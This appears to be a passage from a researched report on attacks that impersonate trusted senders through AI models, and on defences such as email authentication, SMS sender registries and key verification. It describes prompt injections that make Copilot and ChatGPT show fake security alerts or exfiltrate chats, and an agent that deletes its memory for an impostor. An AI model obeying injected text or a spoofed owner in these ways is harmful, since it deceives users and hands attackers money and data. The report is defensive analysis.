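| First sender in the queue | How often | Chance of compliance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or colleague | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Friend or relative | 40% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Business or other sender | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| **All senders** | **100%** | | **10.0%** |

In this example, a colleague's name comes first in a fifth of cases, and those cases account for more than half of the victims. Sending the messages during office hours might put a colleague's name first more often, which would make the attack more effective without any research on individuals.

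The actual number of victims could also be far from the expected value. A 30% chance that the forgery works could mean that it works on 30% of phones. But because Gemini runs on the same few models for everyone, it could also mean a 30% chance that the forgery works on nearly all phones and a 70% chance that it works on none. The expected value would still be 600 victims, but the actual number would be either about 2,000 or zero. An attacker can improve those odds by testing the message on their own phone first.

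For the same reason, one change on Google's servers can protect everyone at once. If a better classifier cut an attack's chance of success from 30% to 0.3%, the expected number of victims would fall from 600 to 6. No single company can stop spear phishing this way, because it arrives through many services and its success depends on each reader's judgement.

Of the four terms, the attacker chooses only the number of messages, within whatever limits networks and apps place on bulk sending. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the other three:

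- **Share read by an assistant.** Google and Apple may be able to count this for their own products. It probably varies a great deal, since someone who drives for a living may listen to messages all day.
- **Chance the forgery works.** SafeBreach's videos show forgeries that worked, but the company doesn't report how many attempts it made. One success in one attempt would be statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and researchers normally film a version that they already know works.
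- **Chance the user complies.** SafeBreach didn't test this on anyone. The Indiana students read their emails on a screen, and HAT-Lab didn't test false requests from contacts.

Small errors in these three numbers compound. If each were three times as high as in the example, there would be 16,200 victims, and if each were a third as high, there would be about 22. The demonstrations establish that the second number was above zero in 2025, but they can't narrow the range much further.

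### Borrowing the assistant's own authority

A forged message from Helen relies on Marta's trust in Helen. Other researchers have exploited users' trust in the assistant itself, getting it to make a stranger's text seem credible without naming any contact.

In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on an early demonstration by the security researcher Michael Bargury. An attacker emails a company and claims that a bank account belongs to one of its trusted partners. When an employee later asks Copilot for the partner's bank details, Copilot can answer from the attacker's email. Bargury didn't need to break into any email account. The employee may never see the email, and Copilot's answer seems to come from the company's own records.

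In *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, the security company Permiso reported that text in an email made Copilot add a false security alert to an otherwise normal summary. The alert warned of an unrecognised sign-in and included a link. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent messages from the user's Teams chats and put them in the link, so clicking it would have sent them to the attacker.

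The results depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button refused to summarise an email with a short, obvious injection, but was less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, though it also followed the injected instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text. Permiso doesn't say how many tests it ran, so these differences can't reliably rank the three, but they are a reason to test each version of an assistant separately.

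Permiso considers trust transfer the main danger. It argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not Copilot's summary panel, so a warning that would look suspicious in an email looks official in the panel. This is plausible, but Permiso tested only software, not people. Warnings that demand urgent action are also a familiar form of phishing, and an experiment could easily measure whether people are less suspicious of them in a Copilot summary.

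Permiso reported the problem on 23 January, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft finished its fix on 11 March and published a CVE the next day.

A second demonstration, Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, put the text in a web page instead of an email. The victim visited the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then displayed a notice that a new device had been added to the victim's account, with a working link chosen by the attacker. In another version, the notice came with a QR code. Scanning such a code opens the link on the victim's phone, where the link checks on their computer don't apply.

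The attack worked with a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and with an ordinary web page that Permiso had set up. Firefox only passed the page to ChatGPT, so the attack wasn't due to a fault in the browser. The answer didn't distinguish the page's text from ChatGPT's own.

OpenAI's response was much less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso submitted its report on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports of security flaws. The next day, OpenAI replied that the report lacked the details needed to reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which OpenAI classified first as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier report. On 7 May, Permiso asked for further discussion of the wider impact, and on 29 May it published its findings. Its timeline doesn't mention a fix.

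The word "duplicate" means someone else had already reported the issue, so OpenAI probably knew about it. But neither Permiso nor ChatGPT's users can tell from that word whether the company considered the problem serious.

Fake account alerts have an advantage over blind forgery because they could apply to anyone with an account, regardless of whose message is waiting. But Marta can check an alert without contacting anybody, by opening her account settings directly instead of using the link. A request from Helen is harder to verify because only Helen knows whether she made it.

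### A stranger with the owner's name

An agent can also mistake a stranger for its owner, the person who set it up and controls it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

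One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for private information about other users. Ash refused and referred them to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account still had the same permanent Discord ID.

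The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name, and Ash accepted it. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, so it relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the messages. It agreed to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, its settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign control over it.

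The same person, using the same false name, failed in one channel and succeeded in another, so the lost history is the most likely explanation. But Shapira and colleagues describe a single episode with one agent, so differences between the requests or the model's ordinary variability could partly explain the change. They point out that a single counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and this one does show that a display name can fool such an agent. Measuring how often that happens would require repeating the test many times with several models.

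Shapira and colleagues suggest catching spoofed names like this one by storing the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can recognise the owner in any channel. They warn that this is harder when an agent works across several services, some of which may not offer a stable ID. Even on Discord, the ID protects the owner only if the agent checks it every time. It would be safer for software outside the model to check it.

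Chris's name came with permission to do almost anything, so Ash had a reason to obey it other than familiarity. The case therefore doesn't show that a familiar name persuades an agent the way a friend's name persuaded the Indiana students. The equivalent in Marta's office would be a thief posing as Marta to her own agent.

A researcher impersonating the owner also invented an emergency, included defamatory claims about someone, and asked an agent to tell others. The agent emailed its full mailing list. The recipients would have received a message from the agent's real account, with nothing to reveal that a stranger was behind it. Other attempts failed, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing.

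### A hijacked account with an assistant inside

A thief who takes over Helen's account can also use the assistant attached to it. *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), from the security company Barracuda, describes a controlled test of this with Copilot. The test began with an employee's account that Barracuda's attackers had already taken over and ended with a stolen payment of $247,500.

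The attackers had Copilot hide the emails that would have warned the employee about a strange sign-in. They then asked it who ran the company and what the employee had been discussing with the chief executive. Copilot wrote the chief executive an email in the employee's style, with a link that looked like an invoice. When the chief executive clicked the link, the attackers captured the login session and got into the chief executive's account too.

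In the second account, the attackers asked Copilot for a refresher on recent financial emails. Within seconds, it listed a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted a request to the finance team to change the recipient's bank details, again in the account owner's style, and the team sent the money to the attackers.

The emails came from real accounts, so they passed every authentication check, and they referred to a real payment. Wrong details often give phishing emails away, but an assistant that can search months of correspondence is unlikely to get such details wrong. Of the three kinds of false sender, the hijacked account is the hardest to set up and probably the most convincing.

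Barracuda calls the test a simulation, and the chief executive's click and the finance team's payment seem to have been part of its scenario. They aren't evidence of how often real staff would comply. Barracuda also sells products that it says would have caught the attack, so it has an interest in making the attack look impressive.

Barracuda's main conclusion is that the assistant gave the attackers no new privileges, because anyone with the password could have read the same emails, but made the attack faster and easier to carry out on a large scale. In Technology Decisions' *AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat* (2026), the Barracuda researcher Daniel Avulov adds that attack patterns remain the same, so existing security records can still help detect them. Searching a crowded inbox by hand certainly takes longer than asking Copilot, but Barracuda didn't time the same attack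 without an assistant, so we don't know how much time Copilot saved.

A thief who needs less time for each hijacked account can use more of them. In the scale formula, this would raise the number of convincing messages rather than the chance that each one works. Thieves also have less reason to choose blind forgery, because an assistant inside a hijacked account does the research that blind forgers try to avoid.

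In Barracuda's scenario, the finance team replied by email to confirm the change of bank details. The attackers had arranged for the team's messages to go to them instead of the chief executive, so they could answer questions themselves, and replying to the same account could not verify the change. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports recommendations from the research, including a secondary check on financial transactions. Here, a phone call to the chief executive, on a number the finance team already had, would probably have stopped the payment.

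## What has been observed in real attacks and failures

Barracuda's $247,500 theft was simulated, but criminals do steal real money by posing as other people. Most of what we know about how often they succeed comes from scams that don't need an AI assistant.

### Losses to impostors

People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020. The agency received more than a million reports of these scams, about a third of all its fraud reports.

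Scammers posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, with bank impersonation the costliest kind, and those posing as government agencies took about $920 million. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to messages about unpaid road tolls. The scammers sending these messages know nothing about the recipients, but many recipients use toll roads, so the sender will seem familiar to them.

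In some of the most costly scams, a false security alert leads the victim to move money to "protect" it. Permiso made Copilot and ChatGPT display this kind of alert, which scammers already use to make money without an AI assistant.

That leaves about $1.6 billion lost to other impostors, such as romance scammers. The FTC's announcement has no separate figure for people who posed as a friend, relative or manager. The total is therefore good evidence that false identities work, though it shows little about how well scammers do when they pose as one of the victim's contacts.

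The $3.5 billion figure is also far too low, because most victims never report fraud. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The agency estimates that all consumer fraud in 2024 could have cost as much as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported losses. Multiplying $3.5 billion by 16 gives $56 billion, which is probably too high because people who lose a lot have more reason to report it.

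People who reported how a scammer first contacted them most often said it was by text message. Gemini and Siri can read text messages aloud, so an assistant may already have announced some of these scams without anyone attacking the assistant itself.

Criminals also impersonate managers on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executives of many companies and asked each company's accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. The email templates showed signs of AI writing. The million counts attempts, but a single payment for every 100,000 emails would bring in almost $500,000, so the campaign could be profitable even if nearly everyone ignored it.

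The names of chief executives are usually public, so this sender had no need of a blind forgery.

### Phishing from a colleague's real account

Lateral phishing is phishing sent from a hijacked account, often to the owner's colleagues. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) searched 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They found 1,902 lateral phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts. The organisations were customers of Barracuda, which took part in the research.

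The researchers chose 23 of the organisations because these had already reported lateral phishing, and chose the other 69 at random. Of the 69, 14% had at least one incident in the seven months.

Hijacking an account gives a thief the owner's correspondence and contacts, but most of these thieves made little use of them.

| Whom the thief wrote to | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|
| A wide range of people with little connection to the owner | 63 |
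| Many of the owner's recent contacts | 44 |
| Colleagues throughout the organisation | 39 |
| Other organisations in the same industry | 2 |
| Unclear | 6 |

Only 13 of the 180 incidents (7%) used a topic specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. Most emails mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account, topics that could apply to almost any office.

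To estimate how often the emails worked, Ho and colleagues looked for employees who received one and then sent similar phishing from their own accounts, usually within days. By this measure, 17 of the 154 thieves (11%) hijacked at least one more account, 23 in all. Ho and colleagues report a median of one new account for every 542 people contacted. That figure must cover only the 17 who succeeded, because the median for all 154 would be zero. Altogether, the thieves wrote to 41,740 of their victims' colleagues and gained about one account for every 1,800.

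At Indiana University, 72% of students entered their password when an email carried a friend's name. Ho and colleagues found a rate of one in 1,800 among employees who were sent phishing emails from a hijacked account. The Indiana researchers counted every valid password, while Ho and colleagues could count only accounts that a thief went on to use for more phishing. Many of the employees may also have barely known the person whose account was used, unlike the students, who saw a friend's name. The success rate of a typical real attack is probably well below 72% and well above one in 1,800.

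The data are weakest on the attack that would worry Marta most, a single careful request from Helen's account. The researchers' detector looked partly for emails sent to many people, and most of the other cases were reported by employees who had noticed something wrong. Both methods could easily miss a thief who wrote only to Marta and convinced her.

About a third of the thieves put in extra effort to be convincing or to avoid detection. One replied to recipients who asked whether an email was genuine, then deleted the evidence from the owner's mailbox. This is a real precedent for the part of Barracuda's Copilot test in which the attackers arranged to answer the finance team's questions themselves.

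Language models may have made tailored messages more common since 2018, because they can quickly search a stolen inbox for a suitable topic. Recent measurements don't show whether this has happened. Barracuda found that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover a month, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*. That figure isn't comparable with the 14% from 2018, because an attacker can take over an account without sending phishing from it.

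Thieves also hijack messaging accounts. In December 2025, the security company Gen described a WhatsApp campaign it called GhostPairing. People received a link from a contact's account, and those who followed it were tricked into connecting the thief's browser to their own account. The thief could then read their chats and send the same link to their contacts. An assistant would announce such a message under the contact's saved name, because it did come from the contact's account.

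### Emails written for an AI summariser

Early reports of criminals targeting assistants gave very little detail. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) stated that the company's analysts had found harmless-looking emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The article gives no count, and its main example is a flaw in Copilot that Microsoft had already fixed. Much of the rest describes what attackers could do, such as making an assistant prioritize an "urgent" email from a fake executive, without making clear how much of it had happened.

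In October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign of emails aimed at both a person and an AI summariser (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The sample it analysed looked like ordinary internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient.

Some phishing emails targeted both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. The reader would find a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen login details. If the reader overlooked the email, hidden instructions could make the assistant's summary describe it as legitimate or urgent, which gave the sender a second chance. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), written for the security company Malwarebytes, warns that a tool people trust could recommend an email they had wisely ignored.

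Another of Barracuda's examples is closer to Marta's work. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summariser to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change would send the supplier's next payment to the thief.

The false task resembles Permiso's false alerts more than SafeBreach's forged messages, because it would seem to come from the assistant rather than from Helen. The assistant would add a job to Marta's list, apparently after reading her email and working out what needed doing. Marta might check a request from Helen by phoning her, but a task from the assistant gives her no obvious person to phone, so she would have to think of calling the supplier.

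The thief gets money only if the software passes the email's hidden text to the model, the model obeys it, and the employee carries out the task. Arntz notes that the first step depends on how the particular tool prepares emails. Permiso's tests showed that the first two steps sometimes succeeded in Copilot before Microsoft's fix in March 2026. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz mentions an assistant that obeyed the October emails or a company that lost money.

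Barracuda also didn't disclose how widespread the campaign was, though it has given a count for another kind of attack. In July, Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reported that the company had identified more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless text that the recipient couldn't see. The text was meant to mislead mail filters, including ones that use AI, not to change what an assistant told anyone.

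Barracuda may have given no count for October because it had found only a few such emails, or because they are hard to count. Searching for hidden text wouldn't be enough, because the padded emails would far outnumber the ones meant for assistants. Ordinary newsletters also contain hidden text, which supplies the preview line in an inbox. Someone would have to work out what the text was for. No large mail provider appears to have published a count of phishing emails written for assistants.

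Some of Barracuda's other examples involve no false sender. One was a CV with a hidden request for an AI screening tool to give it top marks. The applicant presumably used their own name, so verifying the sender wouldn't have helped the employer.

### Summaries that went wrong without an attacker

An assistant can also attribute a false statement to someone by accident. In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple after an iPhone summary of its news notifications included the false claim that the man charged with killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, but the claim appeared under its name.

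A month earlier, Apple's software had condensed a New York Times notification about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into a statement that he had been arrested. This mistake is easier to understand, because the summary kept the person and the subject but lost the difference between a warrant and an arrest. A summary of Helen's messages could just as easily turn a question about whether the accounts are ready into a request to send them.

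In January 2025, Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for messages from friends and colleagues. By the time 9to5Mac tried iOS 26, news summaries had returned with a label that summaries of personal messages did not have.

The public record probably makes news errors look more common than personal ones. Many people can see the same BBC notification, and the BBC has the staff to notice a false summary and a reason to complain. If the phone summarizes a message from Helen incorrectly, only Marta sees the summary, and she has to open the original to find the mistake.

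In early 2025, iPhone users in Australia also noticed that Apple Intelligence was giving priority to some scam messages and summarising them in clean, neutral language. Scam messages usually claim to be urgent, so a feature that looks for urgent messages is liable to pick them out. The hidden text in Barracuda's October sample was meant to get much the same treatment, but these messages got it without any injected instructions.

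### How many forged announcements could go unnoticed?

No real attack using SafeBreach's Gemini technique was known when the research came out in June 2026, and none seems to have been reported since. The October campaign arrived by email and relied on written summaries, so it isn't an example of this technique.

This is less reassuring if victims wouldn't realise what had happened. Suppose Marta hears a forged request and uploads the client accounts. The next day, Helen tells her she never asked for them. Marta finds no request in their conversation, so she may conclude that she misheard, or that somebody broke into Helen's account and deleted the message. The stranger's message may still be on her phone, but she would have to connect it with what Gemini said while she was driving.

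If the victim reported the theft, the FTC would probably record it as an impostor scam that began with a message. A few of the agency's million reports could already involve forged announcements without the victims or the agency knowing.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many attacks could stay hidden. Let *d* be the chance that a successful attack becomes publicly known as a forged announcement, and *N* the number of successful attacks. If the attacks are independent:

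*chance that none becomes known = (1 − d)^N*

The table shows how many successful attacks it would take before there was a 95% chance of hearing about at least one.

| Chance that each attack becomes known | Successful attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 4.8% | 61 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In research that the FTC cites, 4.8% of fraud victims complained. The chance that a case involving a forged announcement becomes public is probably lower, because the victim must also recognise the assistant's part in the fraud and somebody must publish the case.

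In the earlier illustration, a million blind forgeries produced 600 victims. If each case had a 1% chance of becoming known, the probability of hearing about none of them would be only 0.2%. If each had a 0.1% chance, that probability would be 55%. The lack of known cases since June is therefore fairly good evidence against very large campaigns, but it doesn't rule out dozens of victims, or perhaps even hundreds.

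However, victims of one campaign aren't really independent, because they would all have received similar text. An investigator who understood one case could search for the rest. The first case is no easier to solve, but after that a large campaign is harder to hide than the formula suggests.

Attacks are undercounted when victims stay quiet, but security companies are biased toward overstating the threat. Barracuda's July 2025 article ends by recommending the company's products, and Malwarebytes sells security software too. Both gain customers when people worry about a new threat. They can increase that worry without inventing anything, by describing what an email could do and leaving out how many such emails they have seen.

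But a company with a commercial interest can still produce research that isn't alarmist. Barracuda's employees also worked on the lateral phishing paper, which found that most attackers sent generic messages and compromised very few recipients' accounts. The paper gives its counts, explains how the researchers identified successful attacks, and notes that they probably missed some. The October report would be much more useful if it gave even its counts.

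Google is best placed to find out whether people are attempting these attacks on Gemini, because its content classifier checks notifications for signs of an injection. The number of suspicious notifications the classifier has blocked, with an estimate of how many were harmless, would show this, although the count would exclude any forgery the classifier failed to recognise.

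## Measures that establish who sent a message

Google's classifier checks a notification after the message has reached the phone. Mail providers, mobile carriers and app makers can act earlier, before any model reads Helen's message. A mail provider can check which company's servers sent an email, a carrier can check whether a business may use the name on a text, and a messaging app can check which device sent an encrypted message, but none of them can confirm that Helen wrote the message.

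### Which company's servers sent an email

SMTP, the protocol that carries email, lets a sender put any address in the "from" field. Suppose Marta's mail provider receives an email that seems to come from Helen's work address. Three additions to SMTP let the provider check the domain in that address, the part after the @ sign.

1. **SPF:** Helen's company publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. Marta's provider checks that the server delivering this email is on the list.
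2. **DKIM:** The company's mail server signs the email with a private key. Marta's provider looks up the matching public key and uses it to check the signature.
3. **DMARC:** The company publishes a policy for emails that fail, which can ask the provider to reject them, treat them with caution or do nothing special. DMARC also requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the address Marta sees.

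An email that passes came from a server the company authorised. The checks don't cover the display name, so a thief can write "Helen Ward" in front of an address at a domain the thief owns. That email passes all three checks because it did come from the thief's domain. Many mail apps show only the display name until the reader taps on it. Emails from Helen's hijacked account also pass, as emails from stolen accounts did in Barracuda's Copilot test.

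The checks also depend on companies setting them up. *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) reports a January 2018 scan of the domains of a million popular websites. Only 44.9% had a valid SPF record and 5.1% a valid DMARC record, and 0.6% had a policy that receivers should reject emails that failed. Adoption has grown since then, partly because Gmail has required bulk senders to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC since February 2024. But a sender can meet the DMARC requirement with a policy that requests no action against emails that fail.

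Hu and Wang also sent forged emails to their own accounts at 35 mail providers, and 34 delivered some of them to the inbox. Many providers deliver emails that fail the checks because blocking them all would also block real ones from companies that haven't set up their records. Posing as one of the recipient's contacts helped forged emails get through. Hotmail blocked every forged email in the main test, but delivered one with a warning when the address belonged to a saved contact.

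At 25 of the providers, the mail app looked up the forged address and also showed the real contact's photo, name card or earlier emails with the forged email. One Czech provider, Seznam, put a green tick and the words "trusted address" beside a forged address.

These results are now out of date. After Hu and Wang contacted Google, Gmail's mobile app stopped showing profile photos on unverified emails. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2020) repeated the experiments on 30 email services and found that most of the weaknesses were gone, but that there were new ones. For example, a service that forwarded a forged email could give it a stronger security endorsement than it had on arrival.

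### Do people heed a warning about the sender?

A provider that delivers an unverified email can at least warn the reader. In 2018, only nine of the 35 providers did so, and only four of the 28 with their own mobile app showed the warning in the app.

Hu and Wang tested such a warning on 488 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants first answered a survey about their email habits and were paid, so they thought the study was over. Ten days later, the researchers sent them an email that appeared to come from the website's technical support. About half of the participants received a version with a text warning that the sender was unverified.

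| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Received the email | 176 | 179 |
| Opened it | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicked, as a share of those who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The difference of 11.7 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 26 points to an increase of 3. To have a good chance of detecting a difference this size, an experiment would need about 280 people in each group to open the email, roughly three times as many as did. Hu and Wang call the effect moderately positive, but their data are also compatible with no effect. The more secure finding is that over a third of the people who opened an email with a warning in it clicked anyway.

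The false sender was an organisation that the participants worked through, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would heed a warning on a message that appears to come from a friend. They might ignore it more often, because a friend's name gives them a reason to think the warning is a mistake.

A sign that something is secure can also mislead people. In a phishing experiment on 266 people, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues found that people clicked on 72.0% of the links that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection, and 60.0% of the others. The gap was barely statistically significant. Encrypting the delivery of the email itself made little difference. HTTPS protects the connection to a website, but it doesn't show that the owner is honest, and a thief's website can use it too.

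Verification could similarly help the thief who hijacks Helen's account. Any tick beside her name would be genuine, and Marta might assume the request is genuine too. This is a guess, since Ma and colleagues didn't test ticks on hijacked accounts, but the misunderstanding would be much the same.

### Who may use a name on a text

Businesses usually send texts through an intermediary, which can show a name such as "AusPost" in place of a phone number. A scammer who finds a careless intermediary can use the same name. Phones group texts by sender, so the scammer's text then appears in the same thread as the real organisation's messages, as Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, points out in *About the register*.

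A sender ID registry reserves each name for its owner. In Australia, a business asks its text provider to register the name. The provider must verify that the business has a legitimate reason to use it, such as a matching company name or trademark, according to ACMA's *Australian telcos SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025). When a text arrives under an unregistered name, the carrier replaces it with a label.

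| Country | Started | What happens to an unregistered name |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | March 2022; compulsory from 31 January 2023 | Becomes "Likely-SCAM" |
| Ireland | July 2025 | Becomes "Likely Scam" |
| Australia | 1 July 2026 | Becomes "Unverified", and all such texts share one thread |
| UK | No central registry | Providers must check new names from 15 July 2027 |

The best-known results come from Singapore, where the regulator, IMDA, reported that text scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But IMDA had brought the registry forward because of a surge in these scams (IMDA, 2022), so the comparison starts near a peak and some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The share of scam reports that involved a text fell only from 10% to about 8%.

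IMDA says text scams fell by another 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. The number of registered businesses rose from 198 in October 2022, when IMDA announced the rule, to almost 4,000 by December 2023. However, carriers had also begun filtering out scam texts in 2022. There was no comparison group with filters but no registry, so we don't know how much the registry contributed to the fall.

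Even a very effective registry has limited reach. If 8% of scams begin with a text, cutting those by 70% removes less than 6% of all scams, and only if the scammers don't switch to another channel. Some in Singapore may have switched, since scams that began on messaging apps rose from 12,368 in 2023 to 15,145 in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force. But the number fell to 9,355 in 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Infographic for ASCB 2025*), so any move to messaging apps doesn't seem to have lasted. In the first half of 2026, 89.0% of scam cases began on online platforms, which a registry of text sender names can't protect (Singapore Police Force, *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*).

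*Combatting Scam SMS* (2026), by the Irish regulator ComReg, reports that carriers label about 3–4% of texts that carry a sender name. It doesn't report how many of the labelled texts were scams. One large bank told ComReg that it had received no reports of texts imitating its name since the registry began, which is good evidence that the registry stops the trick it targets. ComReg admits that the registry misses two common kinds of scam. In one, the text comes from an ordinary phone number and names the organisation only in the message. In the other, known as "Hi Mam", a stranger claims to be the recipient's child.

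A sailing club's experience suggests that some of the labels are wrong. Marie Casey, who works for a company that sells fraud detection to carriers, describes it in Commsrisk's *How a Sailing Club Hacked Ireland’s SMS Sender ID Registry*. The club texts its members its bar's opening hours. Because it hadn't registered, its texts were labelled "Likely Scam", and some members thought the club had been hacked. To register, Casey had to say which of 95 intermediaries carried the club's texts. The club's software supplier never replied when asked, so she selected all 95. For a while, a scammer could have used the club's name through any of them. The club eventually set up WhatsApp groups.

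Casey thinks scammers have largely abandoned false names for ordinary Irish numbers, which would make a text labelled "Likely Scam" "almost guaranteed legitimate". The evidence is weak, since it consists of messages that acquaintances volunteered, and Casey's employer sells protection for ordinary numbers. But the argument makes sense. The better a registry works, the fewer scammers use unregistered names, and the larger the share of labelled texts that come from legitimate senders such as sailing clubs. People who notice this will learn to ignore the label, and some may ignore it already. Marketech APAC reported a survey in which 36% of millennials in Singapore were willing to click on links in texts marked "Likely-SCAM".

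Australia chose a milder label, "Unverified". ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) explains that a text with this label could be a scam or could come from a real business that hasn't registered yet. The label is more accurate, but it leaves readers to work out whether the text is a scam. Businesses had registered more than 17,000 names shortly before the register started, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). It's too early to judge the register's effect on scams.

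The UK has decided against a central registry for now. Under Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026), companies that sign up business senders will have to check each new sender name against what they know about the business. A restaurant that signed up to send booking reminders shouldn't be able to text people as a delivery company. Mobile operators must also restrict the use of well-known names. Names already in use don't need a fresh check, but Ofcom expects ongoing traffic checks to catch many of the false ones.

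Ofcom accepts that a registry could work but objects to the cost, part of which would fall on small businesses that scammers are unlikely to imitate. The consumer group Which? responded that Australia's scheme costs less than 1% of the industry's annual revenue. Twilio, which sends texts for businesses, argued that if each network protected its own list of names, scammers would exploit differences between the lists. Ofcom's guidance only encourages operators to share their lists, so this criticism seems fair.

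A registry would not help Marta much with Helen, because a person's texts arrive under a phone number. ISPreview's *Ofcom Introduce New UK Rules to Tackle Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026) describes scammers who pose as a friend or relative texting from a different number. The new UK rules deal with them by limiting how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send and blocking numbers that people have reported. Some criminals avoid the networks entirely by using SMS blasters, false base stations that send texts straight to nearby phones.

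### Names that the messaging app controls

RCS, the successor to SMS, has a stronger check for businesses. A business submits its name and logo, and Google or a carrier confirms with the business that the application is genuine. The messaging app then shows the approved name and logo with a tick. Because the name and logo are tied to the business's account, an intermediary can't simply put a different name on each message. However, if someone takes over the account, their messages will still show the approved name, logo and tick.

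Personal messages don't get this check. In iMessage and personal RCS chats, a stranger can choose a profile name, and the app may show it in the same list as ordinary texts. Scammers in Singapore used this to display names that the text registry protected. Marketing-Interactive reports more than 120 cases that impersonated the postal service, SingPost.

Singapore's police therefore ordered the app makers, Apple and Google, on 24 November 2025 to add safeguards by the end of the month, according to Fintech News Singapore. The companies had to block names that imitate government agencies or filter out messages that use them. They also had to hide the profile names of unknown senders or make them less prominent than the phone number (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google*). Both companies said they would comply.

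The second requirement is more useful to Marta. Blocking imitations of "gov.sg" works because the police can list the names to protect, but nobody can reserve "Helen Ward", because many people have that name. An app can still avoid making a name typed by a stranger look like one from Marta's address book.

### Checking a contact's keys

Key verification is the only one of these measures designed for two people who know each other. Signal, WhatsApp, iMessage and RCS chats in Google Messages can encrypt a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. To encrypt a message to Helen, Marta's app needs her public key, which it normally gets from the app maker's server. If someone tampered with the server, it could supply a different key and let an outsider pose as Helen.

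Marta can rule this out by comparing keys with Helen. Each app turns the keys into a code, which Signal calls a safety number. They can scan a QR code on each other's phone when they meet, or read the digits aloud on a call. Apple calls its version Contact Key Verification, and Google calls its version Key Verifier. If the codes match, Marta's app has the key from Helen's phone. Apple and WhatsApp also check keys automatically against a log of the keys their servers give out, which makes it hard for a server to give Marta a false key unnoticed.

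This proves that later messages come from a device that Helen's account trusts. How well it detects a hijacking depends on how the thief got in:

- **The thief registers Helen's number on another phone.** Her key normally changes. Signal shows a notice in the chat, and WhatsApp can show one if Marta has turned on security notifications.
- **The thief links an extra device to Helen's account.** WhatsApp and Signal usually show no warning, because Helen's own phone approved the device. The GhostPairing thieves got in like this.
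- **The thief has Helen's unlocked phone.** Nothing changes, so there is nothing to detect.

Most key changes are also harmless, because they happen when people buy new phones or reinstall apps. Suppose Marta has 100 contacts, each of whom gets a new key every four years on average, and thieves re-register one account in a thousand each year. She would see about 25 harmless changes and 0.1 hijackings a year, so if she ignored every notice, she would be wrong only about once in 250 times.

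A key change followed an hour later by a request for the client accounts is a different matter. Suppose half of the thieves make such a request within a day, but only one real contact in a thousand happens to do so after changing phones. The odds of a hijacking then rise from 1:250 to 2:1:

*(1 ÷ 250) × (0.5 ÷ 0.001) = 2*

The notice is useful evidence if Marta remembers it when the request arrives. She won't if she only hears the request in the car.

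Few people are likely to compare codes with any of their contacts, let alone all of them. Marta gets most of the benefit by comparing codes with the few people whose requests she would act on without checking first.

### The measures against each kind of false sender

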